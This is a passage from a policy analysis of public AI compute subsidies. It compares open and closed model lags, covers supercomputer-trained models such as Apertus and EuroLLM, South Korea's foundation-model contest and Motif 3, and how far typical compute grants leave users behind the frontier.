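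Part of the difference may have other causes. The private set includes WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, two tests of unfamiliar problems on which Lambert finds open models very far behind, so it may test harder skills as well as use questions that are less likely to have leaked. Some testers with private questions also run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to avoid sending the questions to the developer, and the scores come out too low if those companies run the models badly. Eight to ten months is probably the better figure for new kinds of problem, and four to seven for skills that developers train heavily, such as coding and hacking. None of these estimates covers biology separately, and AISI warns against extending its results to other fields.

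All of them also date the level that open models have already reached, so they can't show how long open developers will need to match the newest closed models. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. It cautions that open models may or may not repeat those jumps.

The true gap is larger still because public comparisons leave out closed labs' unreleased advanced models, as the technology site Tech Jack Solutions points out in its summary of Epoch AI's finding. If a lab finishes a model three months before release and an open model matches it four months after release, the open developer was seven months behind, minus however long it held back its own model. Labs may also release a model to only a few customers. Tunguz noted in the spring that Anthropic had limited its newest model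 to roughly forty organisations.

The hidden part of the gap between closed and open models matters less for judging a subsidy than it first appears, however, because neither attackers nor university researchers can use a model that a company keeps to itself. To spread dangerous capabilities, a public allocation would have to give people more than the best open models already do, and the best open models will keep getting better as long as developers keep releasing new ones. The gap matters more to defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models.

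### When frontier performance reaches home computers

The largest open models don't run on a home computer. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each, so running it requires a server with about eight H100s. Renting one costs $22 to $28 per hour at October's prices. Users can also pay a hosting company to run the model for them.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Its list of work on open models had no newer estimate as of the end of October 2026, but its index allows a rough check. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of an open model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 142.0 in February 2025 and OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 that April, so the small model was 10 to 12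 months behind. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the open model needs about 18 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a high-end gaming card. Compression reduces quality somewhat and the score has a wide margin of error, but the lag still seems to have been within a year in early 2026.

Someone who runs a model on a gaming graphics card doesn't need a cloud account and isn't affected by a shortage of data-centre chips. No provider can monitor what they do or cut off their access. A public compute allocation adds almost nothing for anyone who needs only last year's frontier performance and enough inference for one user.

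## How close have models trained on public supercomputers come to the frontier?

The largest well-documented training run on a publicly owned machine took place in Switzerland in 2025 and produced a model called Apertus. It used about 1% of the compute of the largest known run at the time. An engineer at a company that uses Apertus thinks it was around two years behind the best American models at launch, and free open-weight models were already much better. A lack of compute doesn't fully explain this gap, because other developers have built far stronger models with about the same amount.

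### From BLOOM to Apertus

The first big attempt was BLOOM, which a collaboration of more than 1,000 volunteer researchers released in July 2022. They trained it on Jean Zay, a French state supercomputer near Paris, using 384 Nvidia A100 chips for about three and a half months. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3 from two years earlier, and was trained on 366 billion tokens. By the formula in the first section, its training took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 15% of what Google had just used for PaLM, the largest known run at the time. BLOOM was still weaker than its compute would suggest, because its developers used only about two tokens per parameter, while research from that spring recommended around 20.

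The table compares BLOOM with later models from public machines, leaving out models that companies train on chips governments rent for them, as in South Korea. The largest known training run is PaLM's for 2022 and that of xAI's Grok 4 for the other rows. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies have probably done bigger runs since it came out in July 2025, so the shares in the last two rows are upper limits. The scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, come from *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), whose developers tested their own model and its competitors in the same way.

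| Model | Released | Machine | Parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | Training FLOP | Share of largest known run | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 1.1 million | 3.9 × 10^23 | 15% | not tested |
| TildeOpen | September 2025 | LUMI, Finland | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 1.5 million | 3.6 × 10^23 | 0.07% | not tested |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | over 6 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.3% | 41.9 |
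| EuroLLM-22B | December 2025 | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 1.7 million granted | 5.4 × 10^23 | 0.1% or less | 50.8 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | July 2026 | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 17 trillion | not published | 7.1 × 10^24 | 1.4% or less | not tested |

The best MMLU-Pro score in that comparison was 76.7, from a 30-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in April 2025. The comparison included no closed models, so the gap to the frontier is larger. A broader index would measure the gap better, but Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has no score for Apertus on its current Intelligence Index because it found no public interface for testing it. In April 2026, the price-comparison site CloudPrice listed Apertus at 7.7 on that company's index, in 223rd place.

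### How the Swiss centre trained Apertus

The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, whose Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the main training run, which took roughly three months and over 6 million GPU-hours. That much compute would cost about $16 million at October's lower rental price. The team used up to 4,096 chips at once, but the totals imply an average of about 2,700, or a quarter of the machine. Each chip processed around 723 tokens per second, which implies 30% utilisation, the low end of the normal range.

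Getting there took a lot of repair work. At first, speeds varied widely between runs with identical settings. One main cause was that thousands of chips were reading the training data, some 63 terabytes, from disks that other scientists were using at the same time. The engineers moved the data to faster flash storage. They kept the checkpoints on ordinary hard disks, since these large files didn't need such quick access. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of the half-trained model, from which a run can restart after a crash.)

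The network also caused delays. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, and these exchanges got slower as more chips joined. With help from industry partners, the engineers found that some control messages were in the wrong priority class and getting stuck behind other traffic. They corrected this and combined many small exchanges into fewer large ones. By the end, efficiency at 4,096 chips was around 80% of what it was at small scale.

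Other faults crashed the run. One was a bug in the Linux kernel. A fix had existed since 2022, but the newest kernel the centre had validated for Alps still contained the bug. Another kept copies of files in the chips' memory, which sometimes left too little room for the model. An Nvidia compiler failed only occasionally in small tests but almost always stopped large jobs from starting.

Faults that are rare on a single node (a group of four chips on Alps) become common in jobs that use many nodes. During later reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to score higher, programs on the same node sometimes chose the same network port and crashed. If the chance of a clash is 0.6% per node, the chance of at least one clash on 256 nodes is 1 − 0.994^256, or about 78%, which matches what Coles and colleagues report.

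A storm that interrupted the centre's lake-water cooling also delayed Apertus, as did competition for the machine from work towards a supercomputing prize.

A large allocation is therefore much less useful without this kind of support. A user with 6 million GPU-hours and no engineers to help would probably have lost much of that time to crashes. The staff also followed the run's progress on screens around their offices, so it would have been hard to train something else on Alps at that scale without anyone noticing. The centre is now building what it learned into its standard service, which should make later runs easier.

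### Other models and machines

The other European models are much smaller. The Latvian company Tilde trained TildeOpen on 768 AMD chips on LUMI, as Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) explain in *TildeOpen LLM*. Tilde mainly wanted a model that writes correctly in languages such as Latvian and Ukrainian. For some smaller languages, human reviewers found less than a tenth as many errors in its text as in text from Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024. But TildeOpen scored 59.9% on a translated test of general knowledge, while Gemma 2 scored 69.3%.

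A consortium of universities and companies built EuroLLM-22B, which covers all 24 official EU languages. The University of Edinburgh (2025), a member, says the team trained it on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona. A larger consortium, OpenEuroLLM, has 20 members and time on four European supercomputers. By March 2026 it had trained only 2-billion-parameter research models and planned to train an 8-billion-parameter model next. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) describes getting more compute for the final models as a significant challenge.

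Italy's EngGPT2 was probably also trained on a public supercomputer. Its developer, the IT company Engineering (2025), announced that it was training a new version of EngGPT from scratch on the computers of CINECA, an Italian public centre. In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) report using up to 512 A100s in nodes of four, the same layout as CINECA's Leonardo, but they don't name the machine. Training took about 250,000 GPU-hours and 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of Apertus's total. Utilisation in the main phase averaged only 21%.

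Europe's most powerful public machine is JUPITER in Jülich, Germany. It has about 6,000 nodes of four GH200 chips each, or about 24,000 chips in total, according to Jülich centre slides hosted on Regione Emilia-Romagna's website. At the Swiss team's utilisation, the whole machine could repeat the Apertus run in ten days, but its users have other priorities. In one of its largest AI runs, neuroscientists trained a model on 6.5 petabytes of data from 21 human brains. ChatAI's *Inside JUPITER* says this took 4,096 chips and less than five days, which is under 500,000 GPU-hours. The same team is now building an AI agent for brain research with existing open models, according to NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*.

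Outside Europe, Japanese researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model in 2024 on the Fugaku supercomputer, which has ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Training on 380 billion tokens took only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Someone may have used Isambard-AI or an American laboratory's machine for a larger training run than Apertus's without publishing the details, though a public project with a strong model would have every reason to announce it.

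### What held these models back besides compute

Meta's Llama 3.3 took about as much compute as Apertus. Like Apertus, it has 70 billion parameters, and Ciarfaglia and colleagues put Llama 3's training data at 15 trillion tokens. Yet Llama 3.3 came out nine months earlier and scored higher, with 70.4 on MMLU-Pro to Apertus's 41.9, and 71.1 on a programming test to Apertus's 44.5. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's much stronger open-weight model, took slightly less compute than Apertus.

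Meta and Moonshot could probably run many more preliminary experiments than the Swiss team. EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*, gives a budget of over 10 million GPU-hours for Apertus and the programme's field-specific models. The main run used more than half of that. Still, a public machine has already supplied enough compute for the final training run of a model near the open frontier.

Weak post-training seems to be a large part of the explanation. Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. Before this stage, Apertus 70B was ahead of EuroLLM-22B, as you would expect with nearly twelve times the compute. Afterwards, EuroLLM was ahead on eight of ten English tests. The EuroLLM developers also tried two versions of post-training on similar base models. The programming score was 43.1 with the older version and 53.9 with the newer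 one, and the MMLU-Pro score was 43.0 and 50.8. Even the newer version was modest by current standards, because the developers only fine-tuned the model on example answers, without reinforcement learning, and removed all step-by-step reasoning from the examples.

Restrictions on training data probably also hurt Apertus's performance somewhat. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, told the Swiss IT company ti&m that his team used only publicly available data and respected websites' requests to opt out. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, said that giving up some data affects performance and general capabilities (Ibrahim 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

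But fully open models can do much better than Apertus. OLMo 3.1, from the American non-profit Ai2, also comes with its training data and scored 66.5 on MMLU-Pro with 32 billion parameters. According to Samardzic's lecture notes, an earlier version took about 1.4 million H100-hours to train, less than a quarter of what Apertus took. Ai2's rules on opt-outs may be looser, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those rules. OpenEuroLLM reports that a dataset of permissively licensed material matched or beat strong datasets that weren't limited to such material.

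The Swiss team also chose to cover many languages. Ibrahim reports that the training data includes over 1,800 languages and is about 40% non-English. This helped with translation. On one translation test in EU languages, Apertus scored 82.0 and OLMo 57.2. But when *EuroLLM-22B* compared the models on knowledge questions in the same languages, OLMo led 58.9 to 37.8. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 83.9 on translation and 61.6 on knowledge, so a model can do well on both.

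The main drawback of sharing Alps was delay. Coles and colleagues could move chips between projects, which let them speed up Apertus before deadlines, but sometimes Apertus was left with a minimum number of chips while other work used most of the machine.

These models are weakest in skills that matter for misuse, such as programming and science. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, Apertus got 21.4% right, slightly worse than guessing. Much of this weakness comes from the developers' choices. A team that put more effort into code, reasoning and post-training could build a considerably more capable model with the same compute allocation.

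### Is the distance growing?

Models trained on public supercomputers have fallen much further behind the frontier in compute. The largest documented public run grew about 16-fold between BLOOM and Apertus, while the largest known run anywhere grew about 200-fold between PaLM and Grok 4. As a result, the largest public run went from using 15% as much compute as the largest known run to about 1% in a little over three years. Two runs on each side are weak evidence of a trend, but the direction is consistent with Pilz and colleagues' finding that private supercomputers grew faster than public ones.

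The largest public models have barely grown since. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes Apertus 1.5 as the original model trained further. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on 2 trillion more tokens, which added only 13% to its training compute. It also gained image input and an optional reasoning mode. Imanol Schlag, another of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the aim is trustworthy, transparent AI rather than competition with frontier models.

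It's harder to say whether the gap in capability is growing. The two-year estimate for the first Apertus comes from Ibrahim's interview with Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products with the model. Jaggi is more optimistic about fully open models in general. He told ti&m that they trail open-weight models by a few months, and that open-weight models trail the commercial frontier by a few more.

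The test results for Apertus fit Magnolfi's estimate better. Apertus 70B scored below Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on both MMLU-Pro and programming. That small model was already far from the frontier when it came out in July 2024, so the gap in these skills may be more than two years.

Apertus 1.5 is better than Apertus 1.0, but there's little sign that it is catching up. In *Apertus 1.5*, the Zurich digital agency Liip reports a test of 20 questions. Apertus 1.0 gave 13 good answers, Apertus 1.5 gave 15, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, gave 18. Twenty questions are too few to measure the gap precisely, and Liip's search software caused some of the errors.

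A new foundation model, Apertus 2.0, is due in 2027. EuroLLM's developers have a grant of 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, a third of what Apertus used, to add speech, images and video. Public projects could do much larger training runs if they were given a larger share of the supercomputers that governments already own. A team using all of JUPITER for three months at 30% utilisation could train a model with about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nine times as much as Apertus used and well above the 10^25 FLOP at which EU law adds duties for developers, but about a ninth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

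## Have government-paid chips created new capable developers?

Public supercomputers have mostly produced weak models, but chips that South Korea's government paid for helped a start-up with about 30 employees build a strong one. Motif Technologies received 768 Nvidia B200s in early 2026. By August it had released Motif 3, which scored higher than the best American open-weight models of the time. Motif probably couldn't have afforded this in 2026 without the government, though the larger companies in the same programme probably could have.

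### How the Korean programme works

South Korea's science ministry announced its Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, describe it as a tournament with a total budget of about $350 million. Fifteen consortia applied, ten passed a first review, and the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to test their models about every six months, dropping the weakest team each time and giving the others more help, until two remained at the end of 2026.

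The help consists of chips, data and money for hiring. In the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver and divided them among the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use. It offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

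The teams had to train everything themselves, so the ministry disqualified Naver for using parts of Alibaba's Qwen models to process images and sound. NC AI finished last and also left. This left the ministry one team short, so it held an extra contest, and Motif joined in February 2026. In the second round, the state supplied each team with 768 B200s, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). Those chips have about the same raw speed as 1,700 H100s, or a third of Britain's Isambard-AI.

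The ministry announced the second-round results on 18 August. Teams could earn up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 from experts and 25 from users. Motif came first on benchmarks but last with both experts and users, Kan and colleagues report, and the ministry dropped it. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) puts the gap between the first and last teams at only 4.0 points on benchmarks, 2.4 from experts and 5.0 from users.

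The experts graded things like development strategy and future plans, and the users knew whose model they were testing. Motif's elimination is therefore weak evidence about what its model can do, though the users' low marks may mean it is less useful in practice than its benchmark scores imply.

### How Motif built its model

*Motif 3* (2026), the company's technical report, describes a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 384 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Only about 13.2 billion of the model's 314 billion parameters are active for any one token. Motif trained it on about 12.5 trillion tokens. By the formula in the first section, this pretraining (the main run, before any post-training) took 6 × 13.2 billion × 12.5 trillion, or about 10^24 FLOP, which is roughly 0.2% of the estimate for Grok 4.

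Early in training, the router in a model like this can happen to favour a few experts. Those experts then learn faster, so the router favours them even more and the others learn almost nothing. Motif added random noise to the router's choices at the start of training so that it would use more of the experts. When the routing in a layer collapsed anyway, the engineers replaced that layer's router with a copy from a neighbouring layer where routing still worked.

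The post-training was more elaborate than anything the European public projects have described. Motif first fine-tuned the model on example answers and on complete records of AI agents using tools. It then made seven specialist versions, for areas such as mathematics, software engineering and office work, and trained six of them with reinforcement learning. In one set of tasks, the model had up to 100 turns and one hour to finish a job on a computer, and was scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. Finally, Motif trained one general model to combine the skills of all seven.

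Motif said in July that it had used some 700 GPUs supplied by the government, according to 서 (2026), in *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"*, an article on the Korean news site inews24. The exact figure was 768 chips for about five months, according to 이 (2026), in *모티프, 엔비디아 투자 받는다…글로벌 AI '톱5' 도전*, a ZDNet Korea article. That comes to roughly 2.8 million GPU-hours.

Kan and colleagues estimate the total compute cost, including experiments, at about $15 million. An official at the ministry put the rent for 1,000 chips over six months at about 40 billion won, or $30 million, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. At that rate, Motif's chips would have cost about $19 million.

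Pretraining probably took only a small part of this time. At 20% to 30% utilisation, 10^24 FLOP takes between 400,000 and 600,000 B200-hours, or three to five weeks on 768 chips. Motif could use the rest for experiments, failed runs and post-training.

### How close it came to the frontier

Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August. Money Today reports scores of 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus, 62 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Korean programme originally aimed for 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, which would have required a score above 57. Motif 3 ranked tenth among all models and fourth among open-weight ones. Kan and colleagues call it the best open model from outside China, ahead of the leading American ones from Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines.

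Motif 3 seems likely to be at least half a year behind the world's leading models. Motif estimated a lag of three to five months in July, when a preview version scored 44. But two Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, scored higher than the preview, and the best open models were four to ten months behind closed ones, depending on the test. When a frontier model first performed as well as Motif 3 is hard to tell, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index and older scores may not be comparable.

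The score may also overstate the model's ability. AfterQuery, an American company that finds where models do badly on benchmarks and sells data to improve them, announced that it had been Motif's only data partner. 서 (2026), in *[단독] '독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"*, notes that two of the tests AfterQuery boasted about are part of the current index. Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, replied that his company had bought varied practice tasks for agents, and that a model that gets better at such tasks will naturally score higher. Artificial Analysis investigated at the ministry's request and found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting.

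That answer rules out the crudest form of cheating, but Motif could still have trained the model heavily on similar tasks. Motif 3 scored 10 points higher than the next Korean model, and such training would have to account for the whole lead to change the ranking. The score supports the claim that Motif overtook its Korean rivals more strongly than the claim that it was within a few months of the frontier.

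### Compute, skill and data

Motif's result came more from skill and data than from an unusual amount of compute. The state offered each team the same number of chips in the second round, and SK Telecom had enough chips of its own to rent some out. Yet Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Motif also had the least time because it joined half a year after the others.

Apertus, the Swiss model from the last section, used about six times as much pretraining compute as Motif 3 and is far weaker. The two teams used similar amounts of text. Motif's tokenizer fits more text into each token, so its 12.5 trillion tokens correspond to more than 15 trillion under the other tokenizers in the comparison. Most of the difference in compute comes from the number of active parameters, which is 70 billion for Apertus and 13.2 billion for Motif 3.

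However, the sixfold difference understates how much compute Motif had. Its 2.8 million B200-hours are equivalent to about 6 million H100-hours, roughly as much as Apertus's main run, but Motif used a much smaller share of its chip time for pretraining.

Better post-training also can't explain the whole gap. Motif 3 scored 68.6 on MMLU-Pro before any post-training, while Apertus scored 41.9 after it. Different teams ran the two tests, but differences in method are unlikely to account for 27 points.

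Data is probably a large part of the explanation. About 70% of Motif's training text came from Nemotron, a collection that Nvidia publishes for anyone to use. It includes large sections of code, mathematics and text resembling questions and answers. Apertus probably had less of this material because of its opt-out rules and many languages. Some of the Nemotron data is synthetic, so Motif also benefited from the compute other companies used to generate it.

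The mixture-of-experts design also helped, because it let Motif train a much larger model with the same number of FLOP. Many of the components came from published work by DeepSeek, Moonshot and others. Motif's main invention was a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to each other. In a smaller test model, it needed 9.2% fewer tokens than DeepSeek's version to reach the same training error. This saving is useful but far too small to make up for a sixfold difference in compute.

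Motif also worked about a year later than the Swiss team and had better public methods to copy, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its engineers' skill from that of general progress. But it shows what a competent team can now do with subsidized compute. The data and most of the methods are free, and the team can be small, since Motif had 14 people working directly on its models.

### Would Motif have found the chips anyway?

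Motif was a competent developer before the state helped it. It split off from Moreh, a Korean AI infrastructure company, in February 2025 and released a model with 2.6 billion parameters that June. In November it released a model with 12.7 billion parameters, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. Training that model without the programme took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, two-fifths of the compute used to pretrain Motif 3.

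Motif lacked money. It had raised only $17 million by September 2026, Kan and colleagues report, and buying the compute for Motif 3 would have used nearly all of it. The company could perhaps have paid for the main training run alone, but hardly for five months of experiments and post-training as well.

After August, Motif had to manage without state support. The ministry rejected its appeal in September and offered it no special help. Kan and colleagues feared that Motif might have to leave Korea to find money and chips. But it had secured 1,000 GPUs by early October, according to Edaily's *[단독] 모티프, GPU 1000장 확보…독파모 탈락에도 ‘독자 개발’* (2026). The state now provides about as many to each remaining team. In November, Motif announced that Nvidia would join its next funding round. It plans to release the weights of Motif 4 by the end of March 2027, after doing the reinforcement learning that it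 lacked the time and compute to do for Motif 3.

The public chips seem to have led to the private money. Lim said in an interview that Nvidia's venture capital arm first made contact after the July preview of Motif 3, before the ministry had announced its decision (서 2026, *[인터뷰] 엔비디아가 선택한 국산 AI 모티프…"내년 1분기부터 수익 창출"*). The subsidy therefore made a large difference to what Motif could do in the spring of 2026, when it had no obvious way to pay for so much compute, but the same chips would make much less difference today.

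We can't know what Motif would have done without the programme. It might have impressed investors with a smaller model, or waited until training got cheaper. Since it was already improving quickly, a delay of perhaps a year seems more likely than never reaching this level. If so, the subsidy mostly helped Motif become capable sooner.

### The other Korean teams

The remaining companies needed the state's chips less. The table gives their position before and after they received support.

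| Team | Before the programme | Index score, August 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Models of 2.6 and 12.7 billion parameters | 47 | Lost support in August 2026 and found 1,000 chips itself |
| Upstage | Its own Solar models since 2023 | 37 | About 1,000 state chips |
| SK Telecom | Language models before ChatGPT, and its own chips | 35 | About 1,000 state chips |
| LG AI Research | Language models before ChatGPT | 31 | About 1,000 state chips |
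| Naver Cloud | Language models before ChatGPT, and its own chips | Left before this round | AI for defence and finance |
| NC AI | AI for games | Left before this round | AI for robots, shipbuilding and defence |

SK Telecom and Naver were renting chips to the government in the first round, so they clearly had enough themselves. LG presented its EXAONE 4.0 model in July 2025, a month before the ministry picked the five teams. The programme may have paid for larger models or faster work at companies like these, but it didn't make them developers. Upstage is a less clear case. It is a start-up, but it already had a series of models, and Nvidia also plans to invest in it, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA announces Point2 investment and plans backing for Korean AI firms* (2026).

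The two teams that left early have kept going without the programme's chips. 남 (2026), in *[비욘드IT] 독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다*, reports that Naver Cloud is developing a defence model with an aircraft manufacturer and working with the central bank. NC AI has won contracts for military robotics and automated welding, and leads a government project on AI agents worth 49.4 billion won ($37 million). Both companies now concentrate on particular industries, perhaps because they couldn't compete in general-purpose models without the subsidy, though Naver's technology chief says that security and customised AI were always its strategy. Both still receive other public contracts, so they don't show what a company would do without any state support.

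A better comparison group would be the five consortia that passed the ministry's first review in 2025 but were not selected. If several of them trained large models anyway, the programme made less difference than Motif's case suggests. Nobody seems to have surveyed them, or asked the winners what they would have done without the chips.

### India, Japan and Germany

India has a case much like Motif's. In April 2025, its government chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national model and promised it about 4,000 H100s for six months. Sarvam had raised $41 million and released a 2-billion-parameter model the year before. In February 2026, it presented two models trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Here too, the state's chips allowed a team that already knew how to train a small model to build a much larger one. Sarvam had more private money than Motif, so it might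 have reached that scale on its own sooner than Motif would have.

Japan's economy ministry has subsidised compute for model developers since 2024 through its GENIAC programme. Early recipients included Preferred Networks, whose subsidiary used the support to train PLaMo-100B on 2 trillion tokens. The training took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than Motif 3's pretraining two years later. But Preferred Networks had been building its own supercomputers for years and had released a 13-billion-parameter model before GENIAC began, so it looks more like LG or SK Telecom than like Motif.

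In Germany, a publicly funded consortium of research institutes and companies trained Soofi S with about 253,000 B200 GPU-hours. This is less than a tenth of the chip time that Motif had, and would cost $2.4 million at late November's price. The consortium formed to carry out a public project, so the partners probably wouldn't have trained this model together otherwise. But the model isn't necessarily capable, and some of the partners could have trained models of their own.

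### A much larger subsidy from 2027

The Korean ministry concluded from the August results that its support was too small and too thinly spread. At the briefing, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said there was growing agreement that the country should move away from the contest towards a model comparable to the frontier. In October the government announced a separate frontier project. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), ten times the budget of the existing programme. Most of the money would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, and 800 billion won would buy training data. Participating companies would have to match the government's investment.

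The contest will continue alongside the frontier project, but will now focus more on models for industry and public services. According to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, the ministry expects to choose the two finalists in February, and the frontier project should begin in March. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the country needs both, because companies and public bodies would use the stronger model.

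Ryu said 1,000 chips per team were too few to keep up with the frontier. He also called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, and named China's best open models as a feasible target (안 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*). Motif came close to those models with 768 chips, so the ministry may be underestimating what a good small team can do. But the leading Chinese developers keep improving, and Motif's chief executive says a lack of compute limited Motif 3.

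It will be harder to judge how much the state's support adds in the new project. The companies told the ministry that they could compete at the frontier only if the country pooled its resources. If that is true, the state's share would be decisive. But the companies stand to receive the money, which gives them a reason to say this, and they might have spent some of their matching funds on AI anyway.

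If a single team gets all 10,000 chips, it will have 13 times as many as Motif had, and each will be considerably faster. As of October, the ministry had not decided who could take part or whether to allow foreign investment. Lim said Motif would join only if the terms helped the company.

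## How far behind the frontier does a typical public allocation leave its user?

Motif's 768 chips were an unusually large grant. Most users of public compute probably get tens of thousands of GPU-hours, enough for a training run about one twenty-thousandth the size of the largest known one. A user who trains from scratch as efficiently as the best developers could match a frontier model roughly four years after it appears. The wait could be as short as two years or longer than nine, because the rate at which training methods improve is uncertain. Users who build on other people's models can catch up much sooner.

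### How much compute users get

Britain publishes the clearest figures. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes to time on Isambard-AI through UKRI, the national research funder. Gateway offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours, and Rapid Access, which is for small and medium-sized organisations, offers up to 20,000. Both last at most three months. AI Open Access offers 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or twelve months. Its 2026 round had about 8 million GPU-hours in total, according to the government's *AI open access call*, so at most five projects could have received the maximum. The programme also sets usage quotas over each project's lifetime. The largest grant, spread evenly over six months, can run about 320 chips continuously.

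The European grants are similar. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers small companies up to 50,000 GPU-hours for at most three months. For projects that need more, EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* has a Large Scale route that lasts up to a year. EuroHPC JU's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) lists a separate route for AI in science that offers 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours, or 80,000 to 360,000 GPU-hours at four GPUs per node. European grants can be as large as the 2 million GPU-hours that EuroLLM's developers have on JUPITER.

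American figures are often in dollars. *AI Compute Grants in 2026*, by Granted AI, a company that lists research grants, puts NAIRR allocations at about $30,000 to $500,000 per project. That would buy 11,000 to 182,000 H100-hours at October's lower rental price. "Grand challenge" projects can get up to $3.5 million of Microsoft's cloud services, according to the same source, which would buy 1.3 million H100-hours at that price but probably fewer at Microsoft's own rates. For comparison, the cloud company Voltage Park gave the entire programme one million H100-hours, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*.

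None of the three programmes seems to publish a median allocation. The smaller British and European routes accept applications all year, while the largest grants go to a few projects, so a typical user probably gets between 10,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours.

### From a grant to a lag

Suppose a user gets 32 H100s for 30 days, or about 23,000 GPU-hours. At 30% utilisation, which the Swiss team managed on Alps, the chips deliver 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is enough to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 290 billion tokens, much like the one Japanese researchers trained on Fugaku in 2024.

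In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may have overtaken it that month. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas for its biggest run so far. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies them as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At normal utilisation, that many chips would perform between 5 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, but OpenAI hasn't said how long the run took. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the Texas site now holds the equivalent of about a million H100s, enough to supply the whole 23,000-hour grant in under a minute and a half.

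The user doesn't need 5 × 10^26 FLOP to match Grok 4 in the future, because algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *a* each year, a model that first took *F* FLOP to train will take *F* / *a*^*t* after *t* years. A user with *C* FLOP can match it once that number has fallen to *C*. Solving for *t* gives:

**lag in years = ln(F / C) / ln(a)**

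In the example, *F* / *C* is 20,000. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, the lag is 9.9 / 1.1, or nine years. The table gives the lag behind a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run for several grants and rates of progress. It assumes 30% utilisation on H100s, although some European machines have older, slower chips.

| Allocation | GPU-hours | Training FLOP | 3× a year | 10× a year | 16× a year | 60× a year |
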